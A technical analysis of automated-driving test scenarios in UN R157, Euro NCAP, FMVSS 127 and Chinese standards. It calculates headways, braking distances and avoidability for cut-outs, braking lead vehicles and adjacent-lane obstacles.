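At 60 km/h, a collision is unpreventable only if the vehicle ahead swerves impossibly fast. This agrees with R157, which states that at speeds up to 60 km/h and a headway of 2.0 s, the simulated driver avoids every stopped vehicle revealed by a cut-out. At 130 km/h, a collision is unpreventable if the vehicle ahead moves sideways at just above 0.9 m/s, and with a headway of 1.0 s even an unhurried lane change can leave too little room. Raising the regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h therefore made the cut-out a much harder test.

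Halving the headway also makes the crash severe. If the lead vehicle begins to clear the lane 30.9 m before the blocker, a driver following at 2.0 s stops just in time, but one following at 1.0 s hits the blocker at 74 km/h.

The headway used in the simulation also affects how fair the standard is. If a system follows at 1.0 s and the authority also starts the simulated driver at 1.0 s, the driver crashes more often and more collisions count as unpreventable, so tailgating makes the system's test easier. If the driver starts at 2.0 s, a system that follows more closely must still avoid the collisions the driver could avoid from 2.0 s. R157's example charts for speeds up to 60 km/h use 2.0 s, but the models are only guidance, so the authority decides which headway to use.

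Model 1's "difficult" band is fairly wide in this scenario. With the same delays and braking at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 114.6 m to stop from 100 km/h. At a headway of 2.0 s, a cut-out is therefore difficult if the lead vehicle begins to clear the lane about 31 to 55 m before the blocker. At 130 km/h, the band is about 61 to 102 m.

At 100 km/h, model 2 gives nearly the same limit as model 1, because there is nothing to anticipate until the lead vehicle moves. Model 2 starts to brake 0.4 s earlier but brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and it needs about 92 m. It needs 3 m less than model 1 at 60 km/h and about 6 m more at 130 km/h.

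These calculations assume a straight, dry road and a lead vehicle that keeps its speed and moves sideways at a steady rate. A real driver often brakes before swerving, and the brake lights would give the ego vehicle an earlier warning. The simulated driver also reacts to the lead vehicle's movement even when the blocker is not yet visible.

### When the blocker comes into view

If a camera is in the middle of the ego vehicle, with the rear of the lead vehicle 55.6 m ahead and the stopped car 91 m ahead, the lead vehicle has to move 0.37 m sideways before any part of the stopped car is visible. In model 1, risk assessment starts at 0.375 m, when the driver could see only a sliver of the stopped car. Half of the car is visible once the lead vehicle has moved 0.95 m.

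An automated system can easily lose its reaction-time advantage here. With the 0.35 s delay and 6 m/s² braking of R157's cut-in rule, it needs 74 m to stop from 100 km/h, 17 m less than model 1. But if it waits until half of the blocker is visible, and the lead vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s, it starts reacting 0.575 s later and travels another 16 m, so it stops in hardly less distance than the simulated human. To do better, it has to recognise a partly hidden car or brake gently when the vehicle ahead swerves for no visible reason.

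Some sensors can detect the blocker before the lead vehicle changes lane. A camera may detect it through the lead vehicle's windows. A lidar mounted 2 m above the road can detect roughly the top 25 cm of a 1.5 m high car 91 m away, over a lead car of the same height, but it would miss a pallet. Radar signals can also bounce off the road underneath the lead vehicle and return from a vehicle in front of it, although this works better if that vehicle is moving than if it has stopped. At 100 km/h, one second of extra warning adds 27.8 m, almost all of the 30.9 m that the lead vehicle has to leave in the example.

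A truck as lead vehicle makes the cut-out easier in the calculation, but it also hides more of the road ahead. A truck 16.5 m long puts 12 m more between the ego vehicle and the blocker than a car does, and because it is wider it has to start its swerve earlier. However, a truck 2.55 m wide has to move 0.69 m sideways, instead of 0.37 m, before the stopped car begins to appear. At 1 m/s, this delays the first view by about a third of a second, or 9 m of travel. A truck also blocks the view that a car leaves open through its windows and over its roof. A test with a small car in front may therefore be too easy for a system with sensors on its roof, even though the same test is harder for the reference driver.

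**A longer headway** helps regardless of what the sensors can detect. If the lead vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s and only just misses the blocker, model 1 can stop from 100 km/h with a headway of 1.6 s and from 130 km/h with 2.2 s. To be safe however late the lead vehicle swerves, it would need 3.1 s at 100 km/h and 3.7 s at 130 km/h. The 3.7 s headway is a gap of 134 m, which other drivers would keep moving into in busy traffic.

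Messages between vehicles don't depend on a line of sight. If a stopped car reports itself when the ego vehicle is 500 m away, the ego vehicle can slow from 130 to 80 km/h within 405 m by braking at only 1 m/s². It then needs 65 m to stop instead of 138 m. Euro NCAP gives credit for such warnings, but a car earns points for sending them by reporting its own condition, so an older car without the equipment sends no warning. Satellite positioning can also be wrong by more than a lane width. A message therefore justifies slowing down early, but usually not an emergency stop.

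The ego vehicle could also steer around the blocker. R157 allows an emergency manoeuvre across the lane marking if the system can monitor the front, sides and rear well enough to judge the risk. Model 1 includes only braking, so it may classify a collision as unpreventable even when the next lane is free.

### Cut-outs in Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP tests driver assistance, not ADSs, but it publishes exact values for its cut-out tests. In its current cruise-control tests, the lead vehicle changes lane when it is 3.0 s from a stationary car or motorcycle. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) adds a harder version, with the lane change at 2.0 s. The table converts these times into distances.

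| | Slower test | Faster test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed set for the test car | 70 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Speed of the lead vehicle | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Distance to the blocker when the lane change starts, at 3.0 s | 41.7 m | 58.3 m |
| Distance to the blocker when the lane change starts, at 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 38.9 m |
| Length of the lane change in the 3.0 s test | 44 m | 60 m |

The lead vehicle is large, obstructs the view and doesn't use its indicators. It moves 3.5 m sideways, a full lane, at a lateral acceleration of 1.5 m/s². Testers set the cruise control to its closest following distance, so a car can't pass the test just because its default following distance is long. The lead vehicle drives 20 km/h below the test car's set speed, so the cruise control will probably have slowed the car down behind it. Once the lane ahead looks free, the cruise control will tend to accelerate when it should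 brake.

The 3.0 s test counts only what the cruise control achieves with moderate braking. A car scores one point per run for avoiding the collision and half a point for slowing by more than 15 km/h before emergency braking takes over. In the 2.0 s test, emergency braking counts too, but the car must slow by more than 30 km/h to earn half a point. A car that still hits the target can earn another quarter of a point if it warned the driver more than 1.5 s before impact.

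The harder version is close to the limit of R157's model 1. These estimates assume that the closest headway is 1.0 s, the lead vehicle is 5 m long and follows the same path as in the easier test, and the ego vehicle has matched the lead vehicle's speed. At 50 km/h, model 1 would stop about 4 m short of the blocker. At 70 km/h, it would need 53 m to stop but have just under 50 m, and it would hit the blocker at about 26 km/h. In the 3.0 s version, it would stop in time at both speeds.

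Humanetics' *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), an overview from a test equipment maker, already lists cut-outs at 3.0 s with the test car at 70 and 90 km/h, so these values have stayed the same for six years. Both speeds are well below 130 km/h, where a late cut-out is hardest to survive.

### Chinese standards

China, like the UN, has separate rules for automated driving and driver assistance. An official list of general test items for automated driving, *智能网联汽车自动驾驶功能通用检测项目*, requires tests of how a vehicle recognises and responds to other vehicles that accelerate, brake, cut in, cut out or stand still. It gives no values for these behaviours and does not specify a cut-out that reveals a stopped vehicle.

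GB/T 41798-2022, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2022), sets out track-test methods for automated driving. It is a recommended standard and took effect on 1 May 2023. *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), a September 2025 draft of a mandatory national standard for driver assistance, has separate requirements for basic systems that work in a single lane and for more capable ones that assist along a navigation route.

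## A lead vehicle that brakes

In the third of R157's critical scenarios, the ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle at the same speed and the lead vehicle suddenly brakes. Detection range hardly matters because the system is already tracking the lead vehicle, whereas in a cut-out the obstacle is hidden at first. The outcome depends on the headway, how quickly the system reacts and which vehicle brakes harder.

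### The parameters

On a straight, level road, five values describe the scenario:

- the speed that both vehicles share at the start
- the headway
- the lead vehicle's deceleration
- how quickly that deceleration builds up
- how long the lead vehicle brakes, and whether it stops

The lead vehicle's final speed is easy to overlook, but it affects how much the gap shrinks. Suppose both vehicles brake equally hard from 130 km/h and the ego vehicle starts braking one second later. The gap shrinks by 13.9 m if the lead vehicle slows only to 80 km/h, and by 36.1 m if it stops.

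When a lead vehicle drives at a lower constant speed, the ego vehicle closes in on it from far away at a steady rate, so the main difficulty is recognising it early enough, as with a stationary car. When a lead vehicle brakes, however, the closing speed starts at zero and grows. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the closing speed is only 1.2 m/s after 0.2 s, and the gap has shrunk by 12 cm. A radar can pick up the change in speed well before the change in distance becomes obvious. Brake lights show that the driver is braking, but usually not how hard.

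### The gap needed

Let v be the common speed, t the ego vehicle's reaction time, b its braking and B the lead vehicle's braking. The ego vehicle needs vt + v²/2b to stop. The lead vehicle travels v²/2B before it stops, and the ego vehicle can use that distance as well as the gap. The gap must therefore be at least

gap = vt + (v²/2)(1/b − 1/B)

Dividing by v gives the headway:

headway = t + (v/2)(1/b − 1/B)

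If both vehicles brake equally hard, the second term is zero and the headway only has to equal the reaction time, whatever the speed. The default driver model in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, assumes this, as Alms and colleagues explain. The assumption is convenient for simulating traffic, but it leaves out the most dangerous case, in which the lead vehicle has better brakes or tyres than the follower.

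If the lead vehicle brakes harder than the follower, the headway needed to avoid a collision exceeds the follower's reaction time by an amount that grows with speed. Model 1, the reference driver in R157 that only reacts, waits 1.15 s and then takes 0.6 s to reach 7.6 m/s². Counting half of the build-up as extra delay gives a reaction time of 1.45 s. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g, model 1 needs another 0.25 s at 60 km/h and 0.54 s at 130 km/h, which brings the headway to about 1.7 s and 2.0 s respectively.

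If the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle, the formula can give too small a gap, or even a negative one, because the two vehicles may be closest while both are still moving. When their speeds match before the lead vehicle stops, the gap needed is

gap = bBt² / (2(b − B))

The gap needed to avoid a collision no longer depends on speed. If the lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and the ego vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s² one second later, a gap of 3 m is enough at any speed above about 22 km/h.

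On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, neither vehicle can brake harder than about 3.9 m/s². The difference in their braking therefore disappears, and the headway needed under model 1 at 130 km/h is only 1.3 s, less than on a dry road. But small differences in grip now have a larger effect. If the lead vehicle's tyres achieve a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the headway needed rises by 0.9 s.

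A gradual build-up of the lead vehicle's braking has little effect in model 1, because the simulated driver does not react until the braking exceeds 5 m/s². If the lead vehicle's brakes build up at the same rate as the driver's, the lead vehicle travels farther but the driver reacts later, so the headway needed at 130 km/h rises by less than 0.02 s. A system that reacts to the first sign of braking would gain almost 0.4 s.

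Taken literally, the 5 m/s² threshold also means that the simulated driver never responds to a lead vehicle braking at 4 m/s² and would eventually run into it. The drafters presumably assumed that ordinary car-following would handle gentler braking. Nobody seems to have checked this part of the model against near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues tested the R157 driver models only on cut-ins, partly because researchers have modelled rear-end conflicts for much longer.

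### Following distance in R157

The United Nations text requires an active system to avoid a collision with a lead vehicle that brakes "up to its full braking performance", but gives no number for that performance. If the lead vehicle could brake at 1.1 g, model 1's headway at 130 km/h would rise to 2.15 s.

Another way to handle the uncertainty is to state the limit explicitly. In *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023) simulated a braking lead vehicle on a highway and treated the test as a contract. The test assumes that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than a set maximum, an assumption taken from the standard IEEE 2846-2022. As long as that holds, the ego vehicle must follow the safe-gap rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the lead vehicle brakes harder, the ego vehicle is still responsible for any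 earlier violation, but not for what happens afterward. This makes blame easier to assign than R157's wording does, although a real lead vehicle may exceed the maximum.

R157 also sets a minimum headway for speeds up to 60 km/h. The table compares this minimum with the headways the formula gives for model 1 and for an automated system that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s, the values used in R157's cut-in limit.

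| Speed | R157 minimum for cars | Model 1, lead vehicle at 6 m/s² | Model 1, lead vehicle at 1 g | Automated system, lead vehicle at 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | National rules | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 1.2 s |
| 130 km/h | National rules | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |

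At the minimum headway, model 1 would hit the lead vehicle at all three lower speeds if that vehicle braked at 1 g. At 60 km/h, it would need about 1.5 m more to stop in time, and the impact speed would be 17 km/h. The automated system must avoid this collision anyway, because the requirement doesn't refer to the reference drivers. At 60 km/h with a 1.6 s headway, it can wait about a second before braking at 6 m/s² and still avoid the collision.

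Buses and most trucks have to keep a longer headway, 2.4 s at 60 km/h. That seems about right, since a truck that braked at only 5 m/s², with model 1's delays, would need 2.2 s behind a car braking at 1 g.

Above 60 km/h, R157 sets no minimum of its own and refers to the rules of the country where the vehicle is driving. (The summary by Alms and colleagues extends the 1.6 s to all higher speeds, which the amended text does not require.) French law, for example, requires at least two seconds, which is just enough for model 1 at 130 km/h. The usual German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 1.8 s. At that distance, if the lead vehicle braked at 1 g, model 1 would hit it at about 36 km/h, while the automated system in the table would stop in time. Countries that require only a "safe" distance let the manufacturer choose the number.

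The United Nations treaty record lists amendments to the regulation since the 2023 text, in each year up to 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises one that concerns lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts, rather than following distance.

The duty to avoid a collision when the lead vehicle brakes fully no longer applies if another vehicle cuts in and leaves less than the distance the system would normally keep. The system then has to restore that distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. At 100 km/h, a system that normally keeps a 2.0 s gap and finds a car 1.0 s ahead has to gain 27.8 m, which takes 20 s if it drives 5 km/h slower than that car. If the car brakes at 1 g at the start of those 20 s, the automated system in the table hits it at about 33 km/h.

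### The missing difficult cases

R157 states that at a headway of 2.0 s, the simulated driver can avoid a collision with a lead vehicle that brakes at up to 1 g. The formula gives the same result, but with a small margin. Model 1 stops about 5 m behind the lead vehicle at 60 km/h and about 0.6 m behind it at 130 km/h.

The statement fails at high speed for model 2, the driver who anticipates. This driver never brakes harder than 6 m/s², so even if it demanded full braking at once, it would need a gap of 2.15 s at 130 km/h. Model 2 is the stricter standard for cut-ins, but here it would class as unpreventable a collision that model 1 avoids. The comparison is a little unfair, because model 2 wouldn't follow that closely in the first place. At 130 km/h it starts to brake gently whenever the gap is below 2.8 s, and at 60 km/h it would slow at about 1.4 m/s² even at R157's minimum gap of 1.6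 s.

R157 also states, beside model 1's chart for lead-vehicle braking, that the chart contains no unavoidable area and no difficult one, where braking at less than 5 m/s² isn't enough. At a headway of 2.0 s, the physics supports the claim about unavoidable tests but not the one about difficult tests. With model 1's delays and braking at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a headway of 2.2 s at 60 km/h and 3.1 s at 130 km/h when the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g. At a headway of 2.0 s, such a test is difficult at any speed above about 48 km/h, and a test at 130 km/h becomes difficult once the lead vehicle brakes harder than about 6.1 m/s².

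The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) gives some of the assumptions behind R157's charts and describes how to simulate the scenario for approval. Both vehicles start at the same speed, from 10 to 60 km/h or the system's maximum, and the lead vehicle brakes at up to 1 g on a road with a friction coefficient of 1. The lead vehicle reaches its full deceleration instantly, to match the regulation's charts.

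These settings don't explain the difference, because the calculation above already assumes a sudden step to 1 g. A shorter reaction time would explain it. If the drafters asked only whether 5 m/s² was enough after a delay of 0.35 s, no test at a headway of 2.0 s would be difficult below about 121 km/h. They may also have carried over a chart made for 60 km/h and used a shorter delay for it, but both explanations are guesses.

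The difference matters because the duty to include difficult tests applies only "if any" exist. An authority that relies on the chart could conclude that there are no difficult tests for lead-vehicle braking and choose mild values, even though repeating the calculation for 130 km/h would produce many.

### The R157 track test

The track test must show that the system keeps and restores its distance and that it avoids a lead vehicle braking as hard as it can. Authorities have to run it at least:

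- across the system's whole speed range
- with a car as the lead vehicle, and with a motorcycle if a suitable standard target is available
- with the lead vehicle at constant and at varying speeds, for example following a speed profile recorded in real traffic
- on straight and curved roads
- with the lead vehicle at different positions across the lane
- with the lead vehicle braking to a standstill at a mean of at least 6 m/s²

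As with stationary obstacles, a curve makes it harder to tell which lane the lead vehicle is in. At 130 km/h and a headway of 2.0 s, on a curve with a radius of 1,000 m, the lead vehicle is 2.6 m to the side of a line straight ahead of the ego vehicle, which is more than half a lane width. The lane is even harder to determine when the lead vehicle is a motorcycle riding near the edge of its lane.

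The minimum deceleration of 6 m/s² is low compared with the requirement it is meant to verify. A system that follows with a headway of 1.0 s at 130 km/h, reacts in 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s² passes easily when the lead vehicle also brakes at 6 m/s², because it needs a headway of only 0.35 s. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g, the system hits it at 54 km/h. Authorities may choose a harder test and probably should at high speeds.

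The test specification also does not specify how quickly the braking builds up. Mean deceleration is usually measured only between 80% and 10% of the initial speed, so a slow build-up barely affects the figure. A lead vehicle that brakes from 130 km/h and takes one second to reach 6 m/s² travels about 18 m farther before stopping than one that reaches it immediately, which gives the ego vehicle the equivalent of an extra half second of headway.

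R157 requires public-road tests to cover the response to a lead vehicle that accelerates and brakes, following a heavy vehicle, and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. It only recommends including a motorcycle as the lead vehicle. Testers can't ask other drivers to perform emergency stops, so these road tests mainly check whether the system keeps its distance and brakes smoothly in ordinary traffic.

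### Euro NCAP and FMVSS 127

Tests of automatic emergency braking use the same situation, except that the testers choose the gap. In FMVSS 127, both cars travel at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart, and the lead vehicle brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. In the test Euro NCAP used through 2025, both cars travel at 50 km/h, and gaps of 12 and 40 m are combined with decelerations of 2 and 6 m/s².

| | R157 track test | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP, through 2025 |
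|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to the system's maximum, at most 130 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Gap | Kept by the system | 12–40 m | 12 or 40 m |
| Headway | At least 1.6 s at 60 km/h, national rules above | 0.9–2.9 s at 50 km/h, 0.5–1.8 s at 80 km/h | 0.9 or 2.9 s |
| Lead vehicle's braking | At least 6 m/s², to a standstill | 2.9–4.9 m/s² | 2 or 6 m/s² |

The hardest FMVSS 127 and Euro NCAP cases leave less time to react than R157, despite their lower speeds and decelerations, because their gaps are shorter. If the car can brake at 9 m/s², it can wait 1.5 s after the lead vehicle starts to brake in the hardest FMVSS 127 case and still avoid a collision. This time is almost the same at 50 and 80 km/h. In the hardest Euro NCAP case, it can wait 1.2 s. Under R157, an ADS at 130 km/h with the same brakes and a headway of 2.0 s can wait 1.8 s when the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g. However,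 the consequences of reacting too late are much worse at 130 km/h.

As with the older NHTSA test described earlier, an ADS would choose a longer gap than the 12 m in the FMVSS 127 case, so testers would have to override that choice or have another car cut in. In the Waymo paper *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues note that some safety groups want to apply consumer tests to ADSs, even though the protocols exist only for driver assistance and active safety systems. Waymo develops ADSs and so has an interest in whether these tests are applied to them, but the difficulty with the gap is real.

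The short-gap tests are still useful for the moments after a cut-in, when R157 suspends its requirement. An ADS that also passed them would have some protection against a driver who cuts in and then brakes for an exit.

### Headway and cut-ins

Keeping a longer headway can make hard braking survivable, but the usual objection is that other drivers will fill the space. At 130 km/h, a 2.0 s headway is a 72 m gap, which has room for several cars, and each one that moves in leaves the ego vehicle too close again.

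A longer headway may well attract more cut-ins, but each is less dangerous. When a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of a 72 m gap, the ego vehicle is then 34 m, or 0.9 s, behind it. With a headway of 1.0 s, the same manoeuvre would leave 16 m, or 0.4 s. The net effect on risk depends on how strongly cut-ins increase with the gap, which probably varies a great deal with traffic density.

Giving way also adds little travel time. After each cut-in, the ego vehicle drops back by one car length plus the headway that car keeps, or about two seconds at most. Even 30 cut-ins in an hour would delay the journey by only about a minute. Passengers may still find it irritating, and repeatedly falling back can disturb the traffic behind.

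Longer headways reduce the road's capacity. At 100 km/h, a lane of cars 4.5 m long can carry about 1,670 vehicles an hour at a headway of 2.0 s and 3,100 at 1.0 s. A few cautious automated vehicles make no difference to capacity, but a motorway full of them would reduce it. An automated system reacts faster than a person, and could safely use part of that advantage to follow more closely than a person should. The table above suggests a headway of about 1.5 s at 130 km/h, provided that the system always reacts within 0.35 s and always has 6 m/s² of braking available.

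### The vehicle behind

When the ego vehicle brakes, it becomes the lead vehicle for whoever is behind it. The same formula applies, with the ego vehicle's braking in place of B. Suppose the driver behind reacts after 1.2 s and brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a headway of 1.2 s if the ego vehicle stops from 130 km/h at 6 m/s², but 2.2 s if it stops at 9 m/s². Many drivers don't keep a headway of 2.2 s.

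How hard the ego vehicle has to brake depends on its headway. In the next table, the vehicle ahead brakes from 130 km/h at 1 g, and the ego vehicle reacts after 0.35 s and brakes only as hard as it must.

| Ego vehicle's headway | Braking it needs | Headway the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 7.2 m/s² | 1.7 s |
| 1.5 s | 6.0 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| 2.0 s | 5.2 m/s² | 0.7 s |
| 3.0 s | 4.0 m/s² | 0.2 s |

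In the first three rows, the two headways add up to 2.7 s, so each 0.1 s that the ego vehicle adds to its own headway reduces the headway the driver behind needs by 0.1 s. The system can't control how closely someone follows it, but it can make up for a tailgater by leaving more room ahead. A faster reaction also helps the driver behind if the system uses the time gained to brake more gently, but not if it uses that time to follow more closely.

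Pass criteria that count only collisions with the lead vehicle are suspect because they ignore collisions from behind. A system that followed with a 1.0 s time gap and always braked at 9 m/s² would do very well on the R157 test track, where nothing is behind it. On a road, drivers following at a distance that would be safe behind a gentler-braking system could hit it.

Heavy vehicles make this worse. For example, a truck follows an ego vehicle at 80 km/h with a headway of 1.0 s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the truck reacts after 1.2 s and brakes at 5 m/s², the truck hits it with a speed difference of about 34 km/h. Because the truck is much heavier, the car undergoes nearly all of the change in speed.

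R157 deals with the vehicle behind mostly in general terms. It requires a system not to cause another collision while avoiding one, and to anticipate so that speed changes stay small. During the public-road test, the equipment must record the distance and relative speed of the following vehicle, and testers check for unpredictable behaviour such as braking for no reason. The regulation doesn't limit how hard a system may brake for a real obstacle when another vehicle is close behind. This is probably right, because a system that brakes too gently is certain to hit the obstacle, while the driver behind may still be able to stop or steer away.

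Milder braking can also build into hard braking farther back in a line of vehicles. R157 requires systems to counter this "string instability", in which each vehicle amplifies the speed changes of the one in front. If every vehicle slows by 20% more than the one in front, a 5 km/h drop in speed at the front grows to 31 km/h ten vehicles later. A system with a longer headway can absorb such a drop by easing off the accelerator.

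## Two vehicles ahead in adjacent lanes

A driver who cannot stop in time behind an obstacle may still be able to steer around it, unless a second vehicle is in the way. In this scenario, one vehicle is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, another is ahead in the next lane, and both are slow, stopped or braking. This happens at the end of a traffic jam or, in a milder form, when one truck slowly overtakes another.

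The vehicle ahead in the ego lane creates the danger. The vehicle in the adjacent lane would not be hit if the ego vehicle stayed in its lane, but it leaves the ego vehicle less room, or none, to steer around the first vehicle.

Two vehicles in a row are a different problem because both are in the ego lane, which leaves the next lane free. A vehicle alongside the ego vehicle blocks the next lane only while it stays level. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and its neighbour keeps its speed, the neighbour is a full car length ahead after about 1.1 s. Braking does not clear the next lane in this way when the second vehicle is ahead and slow.

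### Braking against steering

To avoid a vehicle ahead by braking at a deceleration a, the ego vehicle must begin while the TTC is at least

closing speed / 2a

To avoid hitting a stationary blocker at 130 km/h by braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle has to start braking at a time to collision of at least 36.1 / (2 × 8), or 2.3 s. To avoid the blocker by steering, it has to move about 2 m sideways, slightly more than the width of a car. At a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², this takes √(2 × 2 / 4), or 1.0 s, at any speed.

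The two times are equal at a closing speed of 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Above that speed, the ego vehicle can still steer around the blocker when it is too late to stop.

| Speed towards a stationary blocker | Last point to brake | Last point to steer | Stretch where only steering works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 17.4 m (1.0 s) | 16.7 m (1.0 s) | 0.7 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m (1.4 s) | 22.2 m (1.0 s) | 8.6 m |
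| 100 km/h | 48.2 m (1.7 s) | 27.8 m (1.0 s) | 20.4 m |
| 130 km/h | 81.5 m (2.3 s) | 36.1 m (1.0 s) | 45.4 m |

If a vehicle occupies the next lane, the system cannot avoid a collision over the distances in the last column. At 130 km/h, a system that recognises the blocker from 60 m away could steer around it if the next lane were free. With that lane occupied, it can only brake, and it hits the blocker at 67 km/h.

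Whether the second vehicle matters depends on the closing speed. If the ego vehicle approaches two trucks driving at 80 km/h while travelling at 130 km/h itself, it can start to brake as late as 0.9 s before contact, when it would already be too late to steer. In this case, the second truck doesn't change the last possible moment for avoiding a crash.

The comparison leaves out the reaction time, which delays both manoeuvres equally, and the time that brakes and steering need to build up force. It also includes no safety margin at the side.

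Omitting the time needed to straighten up is more serious, because the car is still moving sideways at 4 m/s after the 1.0 s sidestep. If the whole next lane is free, the car can complete a 3.5 m lane change in 1.9 s and still clear the blocker after about 1.0 s. If something occupies part of that lane and the car has to stop moving sideways after 2 m, the sidestep takes 1.4 s and the break-even speed rises to 81 km/h.

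The result also depends on grip. On the slippery road used earlier, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car can accelerate at no more than about 3.9 m/s² in any direction. At 130 km/h, it would have to start braking 4.6 s before contact, but the sidestep would still take about 1.0 s. A free lane therefore helps more on a wet road, although a swerve at the limit of grip can easily end in a skid.

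The result is similar for gentler manoeuvres. Under R157, systems should aim for no more than 1 m/s² of extra lateral acceleration in a lane change, and at that acceleration the sidestep takes 2.0 s. At 130 km/h, braking at 5 m/s², R157's limit for non-emergency braking, has to begin 3.6 s before contact. The break-even speed is then 72 km/h.

### The parameters

Besides the ego vehicle's speed and its distance from the vehicle in its lane, four things determine how difficult the scenario is:

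- the offset, or how much farther ahead one of the two vehicles is
- the speed of each vehicle
- the width of any corridor between them
- whether they brake together

The offset between the two vehicles ahead can give the ego vehicle more room to stop. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 130 km/h, 60 m from a stopped car, and the vehicle blocking the next lane is farther away. The ego vehicle can change lane and stop behind that vehicle instead. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so if the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total and steering uses 4 m/s², √(8² − 4²), or 6.9 m/s², is left for braking. If the ego vehicle brakes fully again after the lane change, it needs 89 m in total to stop, so an offset of 29 m is just enough. With no offset, it crashes at 67 km/h.

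The speeds of the two vehicles determine how long they block the road together. If they differ by 10 km/h, the offset changes by 2.8 m every second, and a gap may open before the ego vehicle arrives. Vehicles that have stopped or are travelling at exactly the same speed stay side by side.

The corridor between two vehicles driving side by side is usually too narrow to use. Two cars 1.9 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, leave 1.6 m between them, and two trucks 2.55 m wide leave 0.95 m. Even if both cars moved to the outer edges of their lanes, as drivers do to let an ambulance through, the gap would be only 3.2 m. A usable corridor therefore usually runs diagonally, past one vehicle and in front of the other.

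When vehicles in adjacent lanes **brake together**, a system may be unable to avoid a crash by changing lane. In the previous section, a system following at 130 km/h with a 1.0 s headway hit the lead vehicle at 54 km/h when that vehicle braked at 1 g. The system had time to steer around it, since steering would take 1.35 s, including a 0.35 s reaction time, and the vehicles would touch only after 2.7 s without any response. But if a car level with the lead vehicle brakes at the same moment, changing lane leads to much the same crash. Drivers in neighbouring lanes often brake for the same queue, so a test designer should not treat their braking as independent.

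### The corridor between two slow vehicles

*Proactive Emergency Collision Avoidance for Automated Driving in Highway Scenarios* (Gharavi, Dabiri and colleagues, 2023) tests a planner, the part of an ADS that chooses its path and speed, in situations like these. The planner makes a new plan every 0.2 s and looks 2 s ahead. It predicts that other vehicles will keep their speed and lane, with some uncertainty, and accepts a path only if the estimated probability of hitting each vehicle stays at or below 0.001 at every step. Within that limit, it also tries to reduce the risk further.

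They simulated four scenarios on a two-lane road:

- **Single obstacle:** a slow vehicle in the ego lane
- **Dynamic corridor:** a second slow vehicle in the other lane
- **Static/dynamic corridor:** a stationary object instead of the second vehicle
- **Complex scenario:** two slow vehicles in each lane and a stationary object

The ego vehicle started at 22 m/s (about 80 km/h) and the slow vehicles at 8 to 11 m/s (about 30 to 40 km/h). Each scenario had one version in which the other vehicles behaved as predicted and another in which some changed speed or lane unexpectedly. The researchers ran 400 simulations in all, varying the starting speeds and distances by up to 5%.

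In the dynamic corridor, the planner steered past the vehicle in its own lane and returned to the middle of the lane. When the vehicle in the other lane moved into the ego lane, the planner switched to the lane that vehicle was leaving. A comparison planner constrained only by the 0.001 limit also got past both vehicles, but it passed closer to them and its average estimated collision probability was clearly higher.

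A third version, which used the exact nonlinear equations instead of an approximation, handled the single obstacle but ran out of valid paths in the other three scenarios. In the complex scenario, it began each search from its previous plan and kept too much speed to avoid the stationary object. This is direct evidence that a planner can pass a test with one obstacle and fail when a second one narrows the road, although this planner was a research prototype and its failure had that specific cause.

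The favourable results are harder to interpret. For the 400 runs, Gharavi and colleagues report collision probabilities that the planner itself calculated, but no crash rate. The 0.001 limit applies separately to each vehicle and each step, so a plan with ten steps and two vehicles could have a total collision risk of up to 2%. In 4% of cases, finding the best plan took longer than the 0.2 s available.

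It is also doubtful that the ego vehicle had to steer. In the complex scenario, it detected an obstacle from 44 m away, a distance it would cover in about 2 s. From there, braking at 2.2 m/s² is enough to avoid a vehicle driving at 8 m/s. Stopping before the stationary object would require 5.5 m/s², slightly more than the roughly 5.1 m/s² that the planner's limits on braking force allow. If the detection distance was similar in the dynamic corridor, that scenario tested whether the planner could find a way through, even though slowing down would have been enough.

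The researchers argue that slowing down is the worse choice because it endangers traffic behind. They compared their planner with the one built into CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator, using even slower obstacles and a last vehicle that braked to a halt. The built-in planner braked several times and then stopped behind that vehicle, while theirs drove on between the obstacles at close to its original speed. They did not measure the risk of a rear-end collision, so the comparison does not show which planner was safer.

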